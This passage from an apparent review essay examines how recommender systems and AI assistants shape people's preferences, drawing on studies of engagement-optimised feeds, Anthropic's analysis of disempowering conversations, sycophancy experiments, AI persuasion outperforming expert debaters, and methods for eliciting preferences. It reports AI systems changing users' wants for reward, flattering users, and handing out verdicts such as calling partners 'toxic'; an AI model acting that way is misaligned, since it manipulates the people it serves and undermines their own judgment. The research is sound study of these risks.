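One compromise is to count the satisfaction of created preferences only when the total gain is large enough. Converting Bob gains 70 points over three steps and 160 over four, so a threshold of 100 would protect him if the system planned three steps ahead but not four. Any fixed threshold would fail if the system planned far enough ahead.

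### The same numbers with a different story

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Working out gives her energy, and energised Diana scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100. These scores are the same as Bob's, and the system's actions have the same effects on θ.

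Many people who would object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no rule that uses only the numbers can get both cases right. Pettigrew's average and the preference-affecting view have the same limitation unless the weights, or the preferences that count, depend on something else about the person. A developer could use privileged reward to favour natural Bob and energised Diana, but the reason for favouring them would have to come from outside the model. Some people would object to nudging Diana too, since she may be entitled to stay on the couch.

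Theories of authenticity suggest that a table of scores for nudges and inaction leaves out how a person's preference changed and whether they would reject it if they understood the change. Conspiracy theories change Bob's view by giving him false beliefs, and he might reject his new view if he understood how he got it. Diana probably knows that exercise gives her energy, and knowing it wouldn't make her regret the workout. She may also have installed the trainer because she wanted to be pushed.

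Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a person's preferences about changes in her own preferences, and they suggest extending it to include them. Bob could then object to the conversion itself, and Diana could say which kinds of encouragement she accepts. But the system could influence these preferences too, and Bob might be grateful once converted. Carroll and colleagues still hope that developers can build assistants that behave acceptably, because people often help each other without a theory of which self they are helping.

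## How platforms and assistants affect what people want

Carroll and colleagues' examples show when a system would gain from changing what someone wants, but not whether existing platforms and assistants do this. Studies of that question measure several different things. Suppose Mara installs a new video app. If she stays up an hour later, her choices have changed. If she comes to think that most adults sleep five hours, a belief has changed, and if she decides that her old bedtime was childish, a judgment has changed. She could do all of this and still want sleep as much as ever. Her desires change only if different things attract her, for example if she stops wanting an early night. Any of these changes might last for years or only a few days, and some might have happened without the app.

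### How engagement can rise while the user loses

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform could harm its users even if its only aim were to make them happy. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

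Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two systems. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current video. If the video appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one. System 2 thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, and it can close the app whenever a video doesn't appeal to system 1. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences.

In the model, v is the average value of a video to Mara's system 2 while she still wants to watch, and W is the value she would get from spending the same time elsewhere. After each video, she wants more with probability q. A video's *moreishness*, p, is the probability that it hooks system 1.

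While Mara still wants to watch, each video leaves her v − W better off, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Once she has had enough, she can't leave until a video fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

expected videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

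| Content | q | p | Videos per session | Net benefit to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish than that | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0, because she stops opening the app |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

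The platform can see how long Mara's sessions are but not how much she benefits. A session of ten videos could leave her 10 units better off or no better off. If the platform keeps raising the moreishness of its videos, her sessions will lengthen until she quits the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

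Moreish videos can also be better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. At p = 0.5, Mara watches six videos and gains 6 units, which is more than she gains from videos that aren't moreish. But if the platform then maximises session length, she watches between 13 and 14 videos and again gains nothing. A platform therefore can't assume that longer sessions are either good or bad for its users.

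This is a possible mechanism for Brown's worry that systems built on behaviour work against the desires people endorse. But in the model, Mara's choices change while her desires stay the same. The model also contains no data, so it can't show how many users are in her position. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. We would expect this if many sessions run too long, though social media could also make people unhappy in other ways. The extra videos count as a loss only by system 2's standard, which Mara might reject at midnight.

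### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what they said they wanted. At the time, the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

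Without the second set, a feed full of angry posts might only show that someone follows angry people. Similar doubts arose about the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite later studies that found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of typical variation). They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Participants liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less than those in the recent set, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site,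 so a company looking only at usage would have considered it an improvement.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each reader from the ten tweets she had rated highest. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because the timeline left out tweets by her opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and the algorithm's.

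Serving stated preferences could therefore leave people with fewer opposing views. The researchers found that they could avoid this by choosing the less hostile tweet whenever a reader had rated two equally. This adjustment is sensible, but it adds one of the designer's values to what users asked for. The result might differ on a real platform. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

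The audit measured feelings and judgments immediately after each tweet, so it can't show a lasting change or a change in what people want. An experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023), which Milli and colleagues discuss, looked for longer-term effects of the Facebook and Instagram ranking algorithms. It found no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards political opponents between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

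One explanation is that these feelings fade quickly. But when an experiment changes only some people's feeds, everyone else still writes for the old algorithm. If that algorithm rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. The algorithm also affects whom people follow. Comparing two feeds on the same platform could miss both effects, so the null result doesn't rule them out.

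### Does satisfying preferences justify a recommendation?

Researchers usually describe a recommendation system as estimating what people prefer and using that estimate to find things that are good for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that this description is meant to justify such systems by their effect on welfare, and that the justification is flawed. In their view, the field has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related, and relies on older economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have undermined. They therefore question whether these systems have any real information about the preferences that matter to welfare.

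A platform that treats Mara's click as evidence of her welfare assumes that the click expresses a preference and that satisfying this preference would be good for her. The first assumption can fail because of present bias, and the second can fail because her desire rests on a mistake. A recommendation can also produce the evidence that seems to support it. If the app predicts that Mara will watch a cookery video and starts it automatically, her watching seems to confirm the prediction, even though she might have watched almost anything the app started.

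The best reply is that preferences are imperfect evidence, but the alternatives are no better. In a separate paper on welfare economics, Fumagalli accepts that preference-based approaches face serious problems, but argues that opportunity-based approaches are no more reliable or informative. This argument is especially strong for a feed, because giving Mara more opportunities doesn't determine which of a million videos to show first. A platform can also improve its evidence, for example by asking people what they value, as Milli and colleagues did.

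This reply supports looking for better evidence of people's preferences, but not treating watch time as evidence of welfare until someone proves otherwise. Of the practices Khosrowi and Beck criticise, that one is the hardest to defend. They outline a research programme to give recommendation systems a better foundation, and don't call for an end to them. A designer could also make the weaker claim that the app does what people ask, which can be defended without a theory of welfare. If Mara searches for a video on pruning roses and the app finds a good one, it has done what she asked. That defence is much weaker when the app starts the next video without her asking.

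### Asking an assistant for a verdict

An assistant can tell Mara directly what to think of her partner, whereas a feed can influence her judgments only through the videos it picks. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of direct influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation *disempowering* to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, or makes her value judgments or actions less true to her own values.

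In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her belief by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgment by pressuring her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or it might distort her action by writing a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her position.

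A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgments, "none" means the assistant helps the user clarify her own values, "moderate" means she regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether she is a good person, and "severe" means she systematically hands over her moral judgment. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels, and confusing moderate with severe counts as agreement.

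Anthropic reports that severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. The figures were 1 in 1,300 for beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each kind appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one common pattern, a user kept asking whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable, and the assistant called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Users usually asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them.

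Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no distorted value judgments in this sample. But someone whose judgment has shifted without her noticing won't mention it, so finding no such cases is only weak evidence that they are rare. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether any change lasted.

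In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. This sample did include signs of distorted value judgments, and users rated those conversations well below average, as they did the ones with regretted actions. They rated conversations in which they had adopted a false belief above average. The ratings probably differed because the signs of a distorted judgment or action often included regret, whereas people who hold a false belief don't know it is false.

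A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings might reward it for giving verdicts. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, and picked the answer with the highest score. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much, so such scoring apparently neither encourages nor prevents an assistant from taking over people's judgments.

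The causes of the pattern are uncertain. In the rated conversations, the potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. All the data come from one company's assistant, and people who use other assistants may behave differently. Two of the four researchers worked for that company.

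### Flattery and attachment

An assistant that tells people what they want to hear is *sycophantic*. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants risked distorting users' beliefs most often by agreeing with what users already believed, and much less often by inventing facts. But the users in those conversations were often looking for agreement and might have found it elsewhere. To separate the assistant's effect from the user's, researchers need to assign people to assistants at random.

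*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five experiments with a total of 3,075 participants. Its main finding is that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. In one experiment, people discussed a situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI and rated the support they received. Another tested whether a single sycophantic conversation changes people's expectations of their next talk with someone close to them. A longer experiment assigned people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI, and tracked their attitudes towards their relationships.

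Because one group had no AI, the researchers could tell whether the sycophantic version had made people less satisfied with their friends or the challenging version had made them more satisfied. The finding concerns how people feel about and judge their relationships. Mara might find her sister harder work than her assistant and still want to see her sister just as much. If she began to call her sister less often, her choices would have changed too. A change that builds up while people use an assistant could also fade once they stop.

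In the last experiment, participants talked to all three kinds of AI, unlabeled and in random order, then chose one to continue with. This choice measures preference better than a thumbs-up does, because each person has tried the alternatives. But participants chose right after the conversations, when any flattery was recent and any harm to a friendship was not yet visible.

Evidence about attachment from real conversations is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues describe users who treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner, gave it a name, celebrated anniversaries and feared losing it. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more likely when the user was strongly attached. The desire for an assistant's company depends on the assistant existing, but the assistant may have weakened these users' interest in other people,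 or they may have been lonely before they used it. About a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy reliance on Claude came from people who seemed to have no human support left, which fits both explanations. We can't tell from these records which is right, because nobody had assigned the users to a warmer or cooler assistant.

### How far an AI can persuade people

Experiments on persuasion give much firmer evidence that an AI can cause people's views to change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes. A control group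 chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

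The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Someone who changes her mind after such a conversation will therefore have many reasons for her new view but may not know which are true.

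Most of the effect faded. Among the 2,782 participants who rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. So one conversation can have a small effect that lasts for months. The experiments don't show what happens when someone talks to the same assistant every day.

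The researchers had measured agreement with policies, which is a judgment, so they also tested a choice. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

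Even the larger donations don't show that anyone acquired a new desire. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so someone who already wanted to help children might have given more because she now believed her money would make a difference, or because refusing felt awkward. The AI was also trying to persuade people, which most assistants are not told to do, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. The experiments show what an AI can do in a single conversation, but they provide little evidence of how often everyday assistants do it.

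Even a temporary change of mind can have lasting effects, though. If an assistant talked Mara into resigning from her job, she might return to her old view of it by winter, but she would no longer have the job.

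## Asking people, and how well they can answer

An assistant could ask Mara what she wants instead of guessing from her clicks or giving her a verdict on her job. Her answer is useful only if she knows what she wants and the question doesn't supply the answer. Psychologists have been testing both conditions since the 1970s, often with stockings, jam and photographs. More recently, AI researchers have built systems that interview people.

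### What people know about their reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgments, and instead offer whatever cause seems plausible, much as a stranger would.

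The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned this reading in 2014, suggesting that shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the others. If so, position affected the choice only by setting the order of comparison, and a shopper who said she had judged by quality was describing her method correctly. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to much more reliably than they can explain afterwards why they did something. Mara's assistant might therefore learn more by asking what she is thinking about as she reads a job advertisement than by asking in June why she lost interest in April.

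A person can know what she wants but be wrong about why. Mara might say she wants to leave her job because of the pay when the real cause is boredom. Her wish to leave would be just as real, but an assistant that believed her explanation would look for the wrong jobs.

*Choice blindness* experiments suggest that people can be mistaken about what they chose, as well as why. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately only 13% of the time. Including those who later claimed to have noticed something raised the detection rate to at most 26%. The other participants explained a choice they had not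 made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

Hall and colleagues got a similar result in 2010 with shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

These choices mattered little to participants, and some may have noticed a swap but been too polite to mention it. Mara would certainly notice a swap in something as important as her job. But the experiments show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a person held the preference before explaining it.

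Explaining a preference can also produce it. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of participants' answers to a political survey, then showed them the altered version. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Their views then moved towards the altered answers they had accepted, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among participants whom the researchers had asked to give arguments for those answers.

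### When giving reasons makes a preference worse

In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested whether thinking about the reasons for a judgment improves it. Students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Those who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55. Those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (0.11). The researchers proposed that people write down whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their liking to fit.

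The experts' ranking may not be the right standard for what a student likes. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home, then asking three weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Students who had first analysed their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it, probably because their original taste had returned.

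Later work limits how far this finding extends. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. Other psychologists had claimed that people make better complex choices when they are distracted than when they deliberate. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tried to replicate this effect with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. Their result counts against a general rule that people should think less, though it doesn't contradict the poster study, which concerned giving reasons.

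Mara's decision about work includes both kinds of judgment. She can calculate whether a new salary would cover a longer commute, and writing down the figures would help. How she feels among her colleagues is harder to put into words. If the assistant asks her to list her reasons, pay may take up too much of the list.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, a method they call *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). The model asks questions for five minutes, using the conversation so far to choose the question likely to be most informative. One version asks open-ended questions, another asks yes-or-no questions, and a third invents cases for the person to judge.

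The researchers then gave each participant a fixed set of new cases. A model that had read the interview estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each one. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when they said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

In the three tasks, participants said which of 16 articles they would like to read, in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 strings of characters looked like valid email addresses. For comparison, some people wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed. In the article task, two further groups rated real news stories, which the researchers picked at random or for variety. The study had 388 participants, with about 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method.

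Li and colleagues measured how much the predictions improved over the five minutes, so a method scored higher if it improved them sooner. On this measure, open-ended questions did significantly better than every comparison method for articles and emails. For the moral question about the loaf of bread, they only matched the written descriptions. With about 30 people per method, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage, so this result doesn't show that interviews are no help with moral questions. When the researchers compared only the predictions after five minutes, GATE's lead was not always statistically significant, so its main benefit may be speed.

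Only the article task was about what people want. The bread task measured moral judgments, and the email task measured beliefs about a technical format. Even in the article task, nobody checked whether participants enjoyed the articles they said they would like to read.

The study also shows how incomplete people's descriptions of their preferences can be. People who described their taste in articles rated the coverage of their description at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. He had probably overlooked universities when he wrote the rule rather than changed his mind afterward.

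People often find it easier to recognise a preference than to state it unprompted. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that applies this idea by showing writers ways a draft could vary, such as being warmer or more direct. Mara might never mention weekend calls when she describes her ideal job, but object as soon as she sees them in an advertisement.

An interviewer can also give a topic too much weight by asking about it. When Li and colleagues tried an open model, Mixtral, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction. Mixtral's questions stayed on the subject, including how such stories might influence food storage and water purification. The participant had never looked into this but said it sounded interesting. Many questions later, the participant asked to talk about running instead, and the next question was whether running could prepare people for emergencies. Someone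 reading the transcript might record that the participant was interested in water purification, even though that interest began with the question.

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences by comparing how often interviewed and uninterviewed participants said yes to each test case. The proportions were similar, which suggests that GPT-4 was not shifting everyone's answers in the same direction. But they would also have been similar if it had made some people more likely to say yes and an equal number less likely. GPT-4 also had no instructions to persuade anyone. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes changes in people's moral inclinations after they used models programmed to favour either duties or consequences.

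In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to ask better sequences of questions. They start with a user's profile, generate questions that the profile answers, and then remove the answers one at a time. The model learns to ask questions that restore the missing information. This method suits someone with settled tastes that the assistant doesn't yet know. If Mara has no settled view about changing jobs, there is no complete profile to restore, but good questions might help her form a view.

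### Feeling understood

People may check an assistant's work less carefully after it has asked them questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations. One met all the stated requirements, and the other two each failed a requirement, such as a one-week deadline for installing the lock.

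Participants who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, even though the question had concerned a different detail. They did not trust the assistant more in general.

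The assistant also tailored its recommendations to people's answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the questions or the tailoring made them less careful. Either way, Mara's feeling that the assistant understands her is weak evidence that it does. It might ask sensitively about her colleagues, then recommend a job that conflicts with something she said ten minutes earlier.

### A dialogue that becomes a reward function

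Many systems that ask about preferences are built on the assumption that people already have them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) assume that people in unfamiliar situations construct preferences as they go, and they designed a dialogue to help people do this.

In the first study, participants watched clips of a blue character gathering apples on a small grid it shared with three others. Each of the four owned an orchard. Participants said whether the blue character behaved respectfully and explained why. A language model then guessed which features each participant was using, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. Participants said which of these features mattered to them, and those whose idea of respect had changed judged the clips again.

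The system next looked for the clip it was least sure about. It measured its uncertainty as:

U = 1 − |p − q|

Here p is the probability it gave to "respectful" and q the probability it gave to "disrespectful". U is 1 if both are 0.5, and 0.2 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. The participant judged the most uncertain clip and explained her verdict. In the resulting reward function, a language model reads the whole conversation and decides on her behalf whether new behaviour is respectful.

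Blair and colleagues recruited 21 people aged 18 to 39 from the University of Waterloo. They compared the dialogue with a system that chose clips in the same way and collected explanations, but offered no guesses or suggestions. The dialogue system predicted participants' verdicts with 68% accuracy on average, compared with 59% for the other system and 50% for guessing. The nine-point gain over the other system could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 13 points. A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, but with so few people, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

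The dialogue was most useful where people disagreed. Participants had very different ideas of respect. One considered only whether the character stayed in its own part of the grid, while three others each used seven features. An ordinary neural network trained on everyone's verdicts did no better than chance, and networks trained on 30 verdicts from one person averaged 59%. The dialogue system did better with only four clips per person. In the driving study, where people agreed more, networks trained on one person's 30 verdicts reached 79%, well above the dialogue system. A dialogue might therefore help someone with unusual standards and little time, but someone willing to judge 30 cases might do better without one.

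The dialogue system may have predicted participants' verdicts better partly because the dialogue changed their standards. Seven of the 21 participants changed their idea of respect enough to go back over the clips, and in interviews several said that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider. Participants judged the test clips after the dialogue, so their verdicts would reflect any new standard, which only the dialogue system had read about. To separate the effect of learning people's standards from the effect of changing them, researchers could also collect verdicts before the dialogue, or from people who never had one.

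### Values cards and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people about values instead of preferences. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, excluding anything that matters only as a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

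GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. If a participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 might ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when they had lived by that value, or whom they admired for living by it. It then wrote a *values card* listing what the participant pays attention to, which they could edit until they were satisfied. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card.

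To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. A value ranks higher if people consider it wiser than other high-ranking values.

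In the abortion case, women with relevant experience had most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". It rose in this ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one of their three cases.

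The main evidence that the graph represents people well comes from the participants themselves. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph. However, a chatbot wrote the cards in polished language, and the choice-blindness experiments show that people can accept and defend answers they never gave. One could test for this by changing a line in some cards and counting how many people notice.

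The stories raise a similar problem, because the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. They could test for this by showing another group a story in which someone makes the opposite change, between the same two values. If most people approved of both changes, the arrows would reflect the writing more than the participants' values.

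Participants were also just as likely to endorse values from a different case (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply beyond the case that produced them. Another explanation is that people approve of almost any value that sounds sensible.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from AI systems to institutions such as markets and regulators. It proposes *thick models of value*, which record why something matters to a person and how her values fit together. For example, an assistant might learn that someone who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The paper also argues that anyone who asks about preferences needs some theory of value to choose which of infinitely many comparisons to ask about. It describes its approach as still mostly theoretical, with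 few implementations. The paper develops the idea behind the cards but doesn't test whether the cards are accurate.

### Mara talks about her job

Suppose the assistant asks Mara when she last came home pleased with her day, and she says it was the week she spent training a new colleague. The assistant probably learns something from her answer, because that week happened before anyone asked about it. It may also have other evidence, such as a message offering to train the next person.

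It then asks what she liked about that week, and she says, "I suppose I like explaining things." This may also reveal a want, but it is the kind of reason Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. Her manager was on holiday that week, and Mara may have enjoyed that more than the training.

The assistant asks Mara, "Would you like a job where you teach people?" She says yes, and adds that she has always been patient. The question may have created the want, since the assistant proposed the job and Mara only had to agree and find a reason. As with the altered survey answers, giving a reason could make the idea last, and by the weekend she might be telling her sister that she has always wanted to teach.

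Finally, the assistant asks whether she would take a teaching job that paid £200 a month less. She says she wouldn't. Her answer may reveal a limit to the new want, or it may only show that asking people about money makes them think about it.

A want that begins with a question can still be a good one. Mara may have had no view about teaching before she was asked, and teaching might suit her very well. But the assistant would be wrong to record the want as something it had discovered, because she might have agreed just as readily if it had asked, "So would you like a job where your manager leaves you alone?"

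### Is the answer truer after reflection?

Reflection can make an answer more stable or articulate without making it more accurate. If Mara says every month that she wants to teach, she may only be remembering what she said the month before.

One way to avoid the question is to treat the reflective answer as correct by definition. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this by defining a person's will as her final judgments after deliberation, which determine her voluntary actions. The paper offers this definition as a practical starting point, and it does make deliberation relevant. But Mara's final judgment might depend on whether the assistant asked about teaching or about her manager, and the definition doesn't specify which conversation would show what she really wants.

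To show that reflection made people's answers truer, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to reflect and others not to, then compare their answers with something the reflection had not produced, such as how people later felt about what they chose. Using interviewers who made different suggestions would also help. If people reached the same answer whoever interviewed them, the suggestions would be less likely to explain their answers.

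Studies use various standards to check inferred preferences, and two further designs are useful here. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) has participants play investors whose preferences the researchers have written, so the researchers know the right answers in advance. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) has participants play a game about privacy, and a language model builds a moral profile of each of them. A few days later, the participants answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer for a discount, and the researchers compare these answers with the model's predictions.

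| Study | What the researchers compared answers with | When they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Schooler's jams | experts' ranking | before the tasting |
| Wilson and colleagues' posters | the person's own satisfaction | three weeks later |
| Li and colleagues | her answers to new cases | just after the interview |
| Blair and colleagues | her verdicts on new cases | just after the dialogue |
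| Klingefjord and colleagues | whether she felt represented | after taking part |
| *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* | the preferences she was told to act out | written in advance |
| *Beyond Value Elicitation* | her answers to new questions | a few days later |

The financial study can show whether a model correctly interprets what people tell it, but its participants didn't need to discover anything about themselves. The delay in the privacy study gives any passing influence time to fade, but saying you would scan a code is different from scanning it. Only the poster study compared people who reflected with people who didn't and later checked how their choices turned out, and it found that reflection led to worse outcomes.

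That doesn't mean a guided conversation would harm Mara, because the students wrote down their reasons for liking a poster with nobody to remind them of what they had left out. A fairer test would take a group of people who are thinking of changing jobs, offer an interview to some of them at random, and ask the whole group a year later how they feel about their work. Since people can get used to a job that doesn't suit them, researchers could also record who had started looking for another one.

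## Protecting the ability to know and judge one's own wants

Even a careful conversation may not show whether Mara's wish to teach is authentic, so her assistant could instead protect the abilities she would need to identify for herself which wants are her own.

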